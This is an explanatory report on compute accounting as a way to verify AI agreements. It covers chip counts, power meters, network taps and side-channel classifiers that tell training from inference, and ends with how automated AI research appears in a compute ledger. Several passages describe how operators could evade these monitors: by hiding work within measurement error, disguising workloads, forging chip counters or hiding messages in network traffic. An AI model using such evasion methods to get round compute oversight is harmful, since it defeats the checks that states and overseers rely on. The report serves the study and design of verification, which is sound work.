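# Why compute accounting cannot reveal the purpose of an AI research program

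## What compute accounting is and what states would want it to tell them

Compute accounting is a way to check claims about artificial intelligence (AI) work by measuring the chips that do it. An inspector estimates how much calculation a set of chips could have performed over some period, adds up the uses the owner has declared, and looks for a gap between the two. Researchers have proposed the method mainly for checking whether states comply with future agreements on AI, with states inspecting one another. States might also hope to learn from it whether a rival's automated AI research (research on AI in which AI systems propose, run or interpret much of the work) serves economic, defensive or offensive ends.

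Compute is the calculating capacity that AI work uses. It comes from AI chips, which are processors designed to do enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. Operators link thousands of chips into a cluster and run it as one installation. Training creates or changes an AI model by processing large amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Inference runs a finished model to produce output, such as an answer to a question or a piece of program code. A cluster can usually do both, and it can also run calculations unrelated to AI, such as a physics simulation.

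### Why inspectors would count chips

A few people with laptops can write most software, and copying it costs almost nothing, so outsiders have little to see. Large AI projects, however, need a great deal of equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, defines large-scale AI work as occupying thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. Such projects cost billions of dollars and need buildings with a heavy power supply. By early 2025 the biggest were already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips. The best chips are also scarce, and governments restrict who may buy them. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American firm Nvidia, was still the most advanced one that China could buy under licence (Reuters, 2026, *Trump,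 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

An inspector could in principle track electricity, data or algorithms instead. Baker and colleagues prefer chips because electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little physical space that searching for them would be far more intrusive. Examining only the AI products on public sale would miss whatever a state or company keeps to itself, such as a model that runs cyberattacks or a disinformation operation.

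Counting chips misses small projects. Models for one narrow task often need little compute, and Baker and colleagues concede that even a leading general-purpose model may not need to run at large scale to be dangerous. Inspection methods tend to rely on random samples and approximations, so a small violation can look like statistical noise.

### Declared and undeclared uses

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the basic method of compute accounting. The operator of a data centre shows what its chips were doing, and an inspector checks those uses and adds up the compute they took. The two sides then compare that total with the most the chips could have done. If too little compute is left over for a forbidden training run, the operator has shown that no such run took place there.

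Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 FLOP per second. Over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), it could do at most about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose the inspector expects 40 per cent of that maximum, or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the operator declares a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and inference of 1 × 10^25 FLOP, the declared total nearly matches the expected total. If the operator declares only the training run, more than a third of the expected compute is unaccounted for, enough for a second run of 10^25 FLOP.

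An inspector can also find a large discrepancy in an honest operator's accounts. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so an operator who doesn't count the repeats might report a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips did 1.5 × 10^25.

Baker and colleagues build an inspection scheme around this sum. It is meant to establish whether the declared uses of compute are what the inspected party says they are and comply with the rules, and whether there are large uses that the party has not declared.

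An inspected party may lie about how it used its compute, for instance by reporting that a cluster was answering customers' queries when it was actually training a new model. Or the party may truthfully report something that breaks the rules and hope that nobody notices, for instance by declaring training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. An inspector therefore has to confirm that the computation happened as described and then test whether the model, the data or the code has the properties that the rules require.

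Undeclared uses can likewise occur in two places: in unexplained working time on a cluster the inspector knows about, or on a secret cluster. The sum above detects only the first. Inspectors have to search for secret clusters, because even careful accounting at known sites won't reveal them.

A scheme of this kind is roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch nine false declarations in ten but only two hidden clusters in ten, the chance of catching a determined cheat is closer to two in ten. A cheat could also split a violation, doing half of it on a hidden cluster and half in unexplained time on a known one. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the amount the rules forbid. They do not expect certainty, and an inspector might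 decide that 90 per cent confidence is enough.

An inspector can use compute totals to find missing compute, but testing a declared model for a forbidden property requires some access to the model, its data or its code, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose technology that would run agreed tests on this secret material and release little more than a verdict. They describe six sets of methods in all, from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff, and say many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested.

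Baker and colleagues also limit what they are trying to verify to technical rules, meaning rules about measurable properties of models, data and code, such as a cap on the FLOP used to train a model or on its score in a test of dangerous abilities. They leave open whether such rules achieve what policymakers wanted. In one of their examples, a treaty might restrict leading models that a state has specialised for military purposes. To make this checkable, they suggest limits on the use of certain data in training, such as weapons data, but they add that small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow applications. An inspector could then confirm that every large cluster had respected the data limit while the military work that the negotiators hoped to stop went ahead on a small one.

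### No inspections so far

No agreement for inspecting AI clusters appears to be in force as of early December 2026. There are proposals, including one by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) for a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training. So far the two governments have mostly agreed to talk. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to their statements as reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

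Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen in November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump argued against global rules for AI because they might slow innovation, while Xi wanted cooperation on safety and wanted humans to stay in control. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither the September statements nor Bessent's account mentions inspections. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice.

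*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from both countries and published days after the Shenzhen meeting, discusses several ways to turn policy goals into claims that the other side could check. It concludes that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. For now, a government that wants to know about a rival's clusters has to rely largely on its own intelligence services. Of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues describe, intelligence work is the only one they list as possibly feasible for a state acting alone.

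### Why a rival's ends matter

In the same interview, Bessent said that American AI laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that were turning up in cyberattacks. An official in Beijing could easily see that lead as a threat. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of this pattern, the security dilemma, in which many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended. Two states that only want to keep what they have can therefore alarm each other into an arms race, because neither can be sure that the other doesn't want more.

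Jervis argued that the security dilemma nearly disappears when the means of defence look different from the means of attack. Peaceful states can then recognise one another, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts acquiring weapons for an attack. Fixed fortifications are the clearest example of a defensive measure, since they cannot advance into another state's territory. Many weapons are harder to classify. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield.

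Research can be ambiguous in the same way. Jervis discusses nuclear missile submarines, which protect a state by guaranteeing that it can retaliate. A government could try to reassure its rival by giving up research on hunting submarines. But it may want that research to learn how vulnerable its own submarines are. The rival, however, sees a program that could one day eliminate its deterrent.

States still look for signs of a rival's intentions, and two that Jervis discusses apply to compute. The first is commercial value: a new railway causes more alarm when it has no commercial use, because only a military reason can then explain it. AI research seldom gives so clear a signal, since so much of it could plausibly make money. The second is quantity. Jervis thought that a state's level of arms spending would still be important evidence when the kinds of weapons it buys reveal nothing about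 its intentions, though he warned that high spending may come from fear as easily as from aggression. A rival's total compute is similar evidence, but probably weaker, because commercial demand alone can account for very large totals.

The three ends can be defined by what a program's sponsors want from it. An end is economic when they want to earn money or raise productivity, as when a company looks for ways to make its customer-service model cheaper to run. It is defensive when they want to prevent, withstand or repel attacks on themselves or their allies, as in research on a model that finds and repairs flaws in a country's own hospital networks. It is offensive when they want to harm or coerce others, or to take something from them, as in a program to build a model that can break into another country's power grid so that an army could shut the grid down during a crisis.

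Deterrence is hard to classify as either defence or offence. Jervis counts a threat to destroy cities as defensive if the state could credibly carry it out only in response to an attack. By the same reasoning, a cyberweapon kept strictly for retaliation would serve a defensive end, but a rival has only the owners' word that they will limit it to that use. A program can also serve several ends at once, and those ends can change because, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors.

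Governments have practical reasons to want to tell these ends apart. Baker and colleagues note that American export controls on AI chips restrict harmless uses along with the military ones they target, and that sellers could recover some of the lost trade if someone could verify how exported chips were used. A government that mistook a rival's medical research for weapons work might speed up its own weapons program, and the opposite mistake could leave it unprepared.

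Suppose an inspector had perfect measurements of a rival's clusters: the location of every chip, a count of every FLOP, the start and end of every job, and a correct label on each job as training, inference or something other than AI. What could the inspector conclude about whether the research served economic, defensive or offensive ends? Real instruments fall well short of perfect measurement, and engineers can improve them. But if even perfect measurements would leave the ends uncertain, better instruments will not reveal them, and states will need either other kinds of evidence or agreements that do not depend on knowing the ends.

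## What chip counts, meters and sensors can establish

Compute accounting comes down to one multiplication:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that a chip can perform. Utilisation is the average share of that peak the chip reaches while working. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies, which rent out chips, apply this formula to every customer and send the totals twice a year to accredited auditors or to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls. A customer could spread its work over several cloud companies, so the companies would probably have to share their figures. The formula doesn't identify who used the chips, so the customer's name would come from billing records.

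The example cluster of 10,000 chips, at 40 per cent utilisation, does about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the inspector can measure this total to within 2 per cent, and the operator's declared uses match it exactly, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP could still have gone on something else. That is as much as 200 of the chips would do in the 90 days, or the whole cluster in a little under two days. The inspector can rule out a hidden training run of 10^25 FLOP at this site, but not one of 5 × 10^23. On a cluster ten times the size, the same 2 per cent error could hide 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

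A percentage error in any of the four factors produces the same percentage error in the total. If the chips averaged 45 per cent utilisation and the inspector assumed 40, they did about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP more than the inspector estimated, roughly six times the 2 per cent margin. The strength of the evidence from balanced accounts therefore depends mostly on how well an inspector can measure the least certain factor.

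### Chips, speed and time

Counting chips relies largely on paperwork and site visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would require every organisation with a cluster above a set size to declare it to its national authorities. The authorities would then collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server manufacturers, and compare them with the declarations. Large data centres are also visible in satellite images. Under the proposal, inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which already have large power supplies, to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre.

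Manufacturers publish the peak speed of their chips, but Baker and colleagues point out that a manufacturer might publish false figures to help an operator in the same country. To check the figures, an inspector could compare a new chip's performance with that of a familiar one, or take a sample chip apart layer by layer and scan its circuits. To measure how long the chips work, the inspector could put an electricity meter on the unit that supplies power to each server. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour (one chip running for one hour), so many ways to measure working time exist.

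Utilisation is much harder to establish. According to Baker and colleagues, it can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the kind of work, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. No external sensor can directly measure a chip's rate of computation, but Baker and colleagues describe three workarounds.

One approach is to assume that the operator ran its declared work efficiently. The example cluster has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 50 per cent utilisation, which well-run training commonly reaches, each chip-hour would yield 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, so the declared 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP should have taken about 17.3 million chip-hours. An honest operator whose chips averaged only 40 per cent would then appear to have 4.3 million chip-hours missing, a fifth of the total. If the inspector assumes a lower figure to avoid false alarms, an operator who exceeds it gains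 compute that it will not have to explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, and perhaps pay them for the work involved.

The two other ways use sensors. An inspector can estimate the number of operations from the chips' electricity use, or check whether the pattern of their power draw fits the work the operator declared.

### What a power meter adds

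Every operation uses energy, so an inspector who knew how many operations a chip performs per joule could calculate the number of operations from a meter reading. A few standard meters could cover a whole data centre, but they would also measure the energy used by the cooling system and the ordinary processors. Metering each AI chip separately is more accurate, but it could mean redesigning the servers and installing thousands of devices.

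Energy use is only loosely linked to the number of operations, even when everyone reports honestly. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) tested how well a model could predict the power draw of servers with Nvidia's H100 chips from the number of FLOP. The model's predictions for training were off by 11.5 per cent on average. The common shortcut of using the manufacturer's rated maximum power gave errors of 27 to 37 per cent. These errors don't translate directly into errors in a compute total, but they suggest that accuracy to within 2 per cent would be hard to achieve.

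Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could miss. They write a chip's power draw as

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power the machine uses for everything else, such as cooling and staying switched on. The meter gives only P. A small number of expensive operations and a large number of cheap ones can produce exactly the same reading.

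On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, the energy used per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of roughly 25. Most of this variation came from the number format, because calculating with short, less precise numbers takes much less energy than calculating with long, precise ones. The values being multiplied also changed the energy used by a factor of almost two.

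Suppose the inspector has confirmed by other means what work the operator declared and which number format it used. That narrows the cost of a declared operation to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The inspector must still accept any reading that an honest operator might produce, including the highest. If the declared work actually ran at the lowest cost, the difference is energy that could have paid for hidden operations at as little as 0.51 picojoules each. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up, the most that the meter can miss, as a fraction of that capacity, is the smaller of

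2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The first expression is the energy limit. Its 2.14 is the difference between the two energy figures for declared work, divided by the energy a hidden operation uses, and its 0.26 comes from uncertainty about P₀. The second expression is the time limit, with a factor of 2 because the number format that uses the least energy also runs twice as fast. More declared work allows more energy use to go undetected but leaves less time for hidden operations. The two limits meet when h is 0.42, where both equal 1.16. In the worst case, a perfect meter could miss more operations than the chip could have performed in the declared format if it had done nothing else.

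That figure is an upper bound, because it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once, which a real operator might not achieve. A schedule that Kimpson and colleagues built hid at least 0.41 of capacity. They also found that an inspector with extra powers, such as re-running the declared work under the observed conditions, could lower the bound to 0.059. If the same fraction held for the example cluster, whose capacity at full peak speed is 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the hidden amount could still reach about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than seven times what a 2 per cent error would leave. They measured only one chip model, using its own energy counter, so the exact values will differ elsewhere, but a power meter is a weak check on the amount of computation unless inspectors combine it with other checks.

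### Network taps

A network tap records the data that passes along a cable. The inspector can use this record as evidence of what the chips exchanged and compare it with what the operator declared.

Baker and colleagues compare several places to put a network tap. Taps on the links between individual chips would reveal the most, but those links carry around a terabyte per second through proprietary connections, and fitting taps there would mean altering some of the most advanced parts of the machine. The links between servers carry around a tenth as much data and follow more open standards, but their traffic reveals less about what each chip did. In either place the traffic could fill a one-terabyte drive within seconds, so the taps would have to keep random samples or process the data as it passed. The inspector would then have to work out from this data whether the cluster had run the declared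 program and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) puts the taps at the edge of the data centre instead, on every cable that connects it to the outside world. A device turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short code that a fixed formula computes from the data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from the hash. The inspector keeps the timestamped hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

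The inspector needs to check only a small share of the records. If a fraction p of them is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When one record in a thousand is false, an inspector who checks 3,200 has about a 96 per cent chance of finding one, however much traffic the data centre handles.

The device also has to prevent hidden messages. An operator could hide information in the spare fields of internet traffic or in small variations in its timing, so the device rewrites the fields and evens out the timing. It also splits the beam in the optical fibre that carries the hashes, so that the operator can confirm that nothing else is reaching the inspector. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device, which has so far only been designed, would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Taps at the edge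 can make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the building, but they do not directly prevent the computation. Cankaya and colleagues do not address which workloads an agreement should allow or whether the declared ones comply.

An agreement could restrict the network as well as record it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes dividing a large cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links within each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry answers to users' questions, but the updates that chips must exchange during a large training run are too big for them. The cluster could therefore serve customers but couldn't efficiently train a leading model, and the inspector wouldn't have to read its traffic. Each group could presumably still train a small model on its own.

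### What a given total can achieve

Even if an inspector measures the total compute exactly, the capabilities the operator could have obtained with it are still uncertain, because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists this algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

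Suppose a training run of 10^25 FLOP produces a model that passes a test of dangerous skills, and negotiators then ban runs of that size. If better methods cut the compute needed to a tenth, an operator can train an equally capable model with 10^24 FLOP and comply with the ban. If they cut it to a twentieth, the run takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP. In the example cluster, that run would fall within the 2 per cent measurement error, so the inspector couldn't tell whether it had happened.

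Even a perfectly accurate meter records a FLOP in an efficient program the same way as a FLOP in a wasteful one. Two clusters with identical totals may therefore produce models of quite different ability, and a rival who knows only the totals can easily overestimate or underestimate what the other side has. Negotiators could lower the threshold every year, but to choose the right level they would need to know how quickly the other side's methods were improving. Baker and colleagues note that leading AI companies increasingly keep those methods to themselves.

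### The physical signature of training

Sensors are better at identifying whether chips are running training, inference or non-AI workloads. The difference matters for agreements that would restrict large training runs but let companies keep serving customers.

Training is a long series of steps, each with three phases. In the forward pass, which is the only phase inference has, data runs through the model and produces an output. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how much each of the model's weights contributed to the error in that output. In the optimizer update, it changes the weights to reduce the error.

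The two extra phases have physical effects. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so training on a passage of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it. The optimizer update is short but stands out even more, because the electric current dips. The chip probably spends most of that time moving weights in and out of memory, which leaves its arithmetic units fairly idle. Large clusters also have a slower cycle, in which the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the whole building's power draw rises and falls with it.

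Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from telemetry, the measurements a chip reports about itself. They recorded nine measurements once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. None of these reveals the model's weights or its training data. Their 1,404 runs covered nine kinds of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

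Rahman and Tajdari then trained a random forest, a program in which hundreds of decision trees each apply a series of tests to the readings and then vote on how to classify them. They never let parts of the same run appear in both the training and the test data. With half a minute of readings at a time, the classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate in telling AI training from everything else. When they trained it on eight chip models and tested it on a ninth, it was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

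The pattern over time was essential for telling training from other work. In a separate test on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 setups that involved no training, and in 101 of them the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic was in the same range as in training. An inspector who looked only at that balance would have mistaken many of them for training.

An accuracy of 98.2 per cent can still produce many false alarms at scale. About 3 per cent of the non-training cases were misclassified as training. At that rate, about 300 of 10,000 chips doing only permitted inference would be flagged. Chips in a cluster often work on the same job, which would help an inspector spot an isolated error but could also cause many chips to be misclassified in the same way. The experiments used at most eight chips at a time, far fewer than a leading training run uses. Rahman and Tajdari expect such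 runs to remain recognisable because the chips have to communicate so much.

Another weakness of telemetry is that it comes from equipment the operator controls. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that whoever runs the host computer can reset or forge a chip's counters. They propose sending the chip puzzles that take a known amount of work and timing its replies, because a chip that is busy with something else responds late. This gives the inspector a rough indication of how busy the chip is without relying on its counters.

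### Measuring from outside the chip

An inspector can avoid the counters by using a side channel, a physical trace of computation that an outside sensor can read. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, sampling the current about ten million times a second. The recordings covered 17 language models, each in inference and in three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers or copying memory.

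Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on language models it had not been trained on. Always guessing "training" would have been right about 55 per cent of the time. Very fast sampling was largely unnecessary. Accuracy was still near 95 per cent at about 38,000 samples a second, because most of the useful information lay in slow changes in the current. Slower sampling should make the sensors cheaper. However, they tested only one chip, and their inference recordings covered the processing of prompts but not the generation of answers, which is a large part of a chatbot's work.

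Rahman and Tajdari tested many kinds of chip but had to rely on the chips' own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp relied only on their own probe, but tried it on just one chip. The agreement between the two experiments is good evidence that training has a recognisable signature. But accuracy falls when operators disguise the work, in the worst cases to about 43 per cent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the chip's supply current while it runs the declared work, and software trained on that recording raises an alarm whenever the current later looks different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. During a day of testing, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of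 declared work.

The monitor's reliability depends on its first recordings. In one test, Kimpson left the idle chip out of them, and the monitor then spent 99.97 per cent of idle time in alarm, which an inspector would notice at once. In another test, the recordings used to teach the software to recognise declared work again lacked idle time, but the separate recordings used to set the alarm level included it. This raised the alarm level so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, with no sign of a fault. Running some known training on the chip would have exposed the fault, because the monitor caught almost none of that either.

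Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking, so one meter covering a whole building would help. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed software that tracks the once-a-second cycle of a large training run as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the software found at least 96 per cent of the runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the cases without one. It needed only two meter readings a second. All the data came from a computer simulation, so the method still has to be shown to work in a real data centre. The software detects a regular cycle, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of work with a similar cycle would also set it off.

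Training may also become harder to recognise as AI methods change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Developers now get better results by using more computation when a model answers, and by adapting finished models. If training and inference start using chips in similar ways, their signatures may become more alike.

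Power measurements carry some information about the type of model being trained, at least on a single chip under controlled conditions. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes a classifier that learned the power pattern of training Llama, a family of language models from the American company Meta. Training runs of Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, were close to that pattern. Inference was further away, and so was the training of an image-recognition model. The training of BERT, an older kind of language model that learns by filling in missing words, fell near the classifier's boundary.

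### The labels these methods can output

Each of these classifiers answers a question that its designers chose in advance, and it can give only the answers they provided for.

| Work | What the sensor measures | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own telemetry | AI or other work; if AI, training or inference |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the chip's power cables | Training, inference or non-AI work |
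| Kimpson | Current in the chip's power cables | Like the declared work, or unlike it |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power draw of a whole data centre (simulated) | A training-like cycle, or none |
| *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* | The chip's power telemetry | A distance from the usual pattern of language-model training |

These five classifiers use broad categories, and none of their labels names a field, a use or a user. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, "training" covers both a program learning to recognise pictures and a language model learning from encyclopedia articles, while "other" includes both a physics simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Researchers have reconstructed users' text from some other side channels, but none of the five classifiers is designed to do that.

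## What automated AI research looks like in a compute ledger

An inspector with perfect measurements could keep a ledger of every job on a cluster, listing each job's FLOP and label. If AI systems do most of the research on the cluster, the ledger will contain a lot of inference, thousands of short training runs and, occasionally, a very large one.

Much of the inference comes from agents, which are language models that repeatedly choose a step, write and run code, and read the result. Every token (a word or part of a word) that an agent reads or writes takes computation. An agent asked to make a training method more efficient might read the existing code, write a change, start an hour-long test on eight chips and then study the log. The ledger would record two bursts of inference with a short training run between them. If the change does well in enough tests, the laboratory uses it in its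 next large training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for months.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them and analysing the results. When people choose the ideas, write the code and analyse the results, they use almost no AI chip time. When agents do this work, it appears in the ledger as inference. The paper proposes the distribution of compute as one measure of automation, because automation could shift compute towards inference for a company's own work. Companies would first have to develop systems that classify their compute use.

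The labels sensors can assign don't match the categories a laboratory would use. "Training" covers both the large run and the small experiments. "Inference" covers running research agents, testing new models, generating artificial training data and answering customers. Reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a model after its main training, combines the two. The model attempts a task many times, which is inference, and a training step then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

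### How laboratories divide their compute

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, and rest largely on financial reports. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of their final training runs, which produced the models they released. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 9.6 per cent of it on final runs. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the money went on experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

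These are shares of money, and shares of FLOP could be different. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between jobs and while researchers fix faults. If final runs took 10 per cent of the chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, and everything else averaged 20 per cent utilisation, the final runs would account for about 18 per cent of the FLOP.

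AI companies also use compute to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference for its products in 2025. In 2024 research had the larger share. For Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, Epoch AI used press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, which it interpreted as covering all research compute. The same reports gave a gross margin of 40 per cent on revenue of $4.5 billion, which suggests that inference for customers cost about $2.7 billion. On those figures, research made up about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending.

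A commercial laboratory can easily spend half or more of its compute on work that no customer sees, and most of that work may be unrelated to training a model that the public will use. This pattern would not be unusual if an inspector found it at a rival's cluster.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 170 times the capacity of the 10,000-chip example cluster. One per cent of OpenAI's capacity would therefore exceed that of the whole cluster.

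### How much of the research AI systems do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is the most detailed account of agents at work in a laboratory. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside developers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company notes that its compute had grown a lot over that period.

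OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Token use grew in every phase between January and August. Writing code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs have grown notably since. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the tokens, and people still set the priorities. Deciding what a program is for therefore uses almost none of its compute. That would probably remain true if agents made those decisions, because choosing a goal takes far fewer tokens than pursuing it.

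A whole research project can also use little compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent in a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. Denain and Wu assume that a chip costs between $1.50 and $3 an hour to rent. At those prices, $18,000 buys 6,000 to 12,000 chip-hours, at most 0.06 per cent of what the example cluster has available in 90 days.

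Other evidence suggests that agents have not yet taken over research as a whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components were becoming automated with humans still involved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments worth thousands of dollars in chip time, but their best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains.

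The two kinds of evidence are compatible. OpenAI counted hours and tokens, while Google looked at results, as did Owen and Bye. An inspector's ledger contains only the first kind of information, so a failed experiment looks the same as a successful one. Outsiders also cannot easily learn who is directing the work. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents at Google's AI laboratory now control part of its compute and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model, but the laboratory has not disclosed how much they control.

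Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to follow these changes and advise using them together, since none tracks automation perfectly. One is the capital share, the percentage of all AI research spending that goes to compute. A rising share could mean that agents are replacing people. But a company that spends $6 billion on compute and $4 billion on staff would go from 60 to 75 per cent by doubling its compute budget, even if nobody's work had changed.

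These metrics cover the extent of automation, the pace of progress and human oversight. The one closest to a program's purpose compares progress in safety research with progress in making models more capable. Chan and colleagues would base that comparison on tests of AI systems and surveys of staff rather than compute data.

### Three programs with the same ledger

Three hypothetical research programs each have a copy of the example cluster for 90 days. The first is developing a commercial coding assistant, the second a tool that defends computer networks, and the third a tool that breaks into them. All three need a general model that is good at working with software, so they run the same experiments and train the same model. They adapt it to their different uses only at the end.

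| Ledger entry (FLOP) | Coding product | Network-defence tool | Attack tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agents (inference) | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Small experiments and tests | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Training the general model | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Specialising step | 4.2 × 10^20 | 4.2 × 10^20 | 4.2 × 10^20 |
| Total | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
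| *Not in the ledger: material for the specialising step* | *Programming tasks and good solutions* | *Software flaws and their repairs* | *Software flaws and ways to exploit them* |

The training figures come from a standard approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The 6 is the sum of two operations per weight in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and four in the backward pass. The general model in the example has 70 billion weights and learns from about 14 trillion tokens, so its training takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

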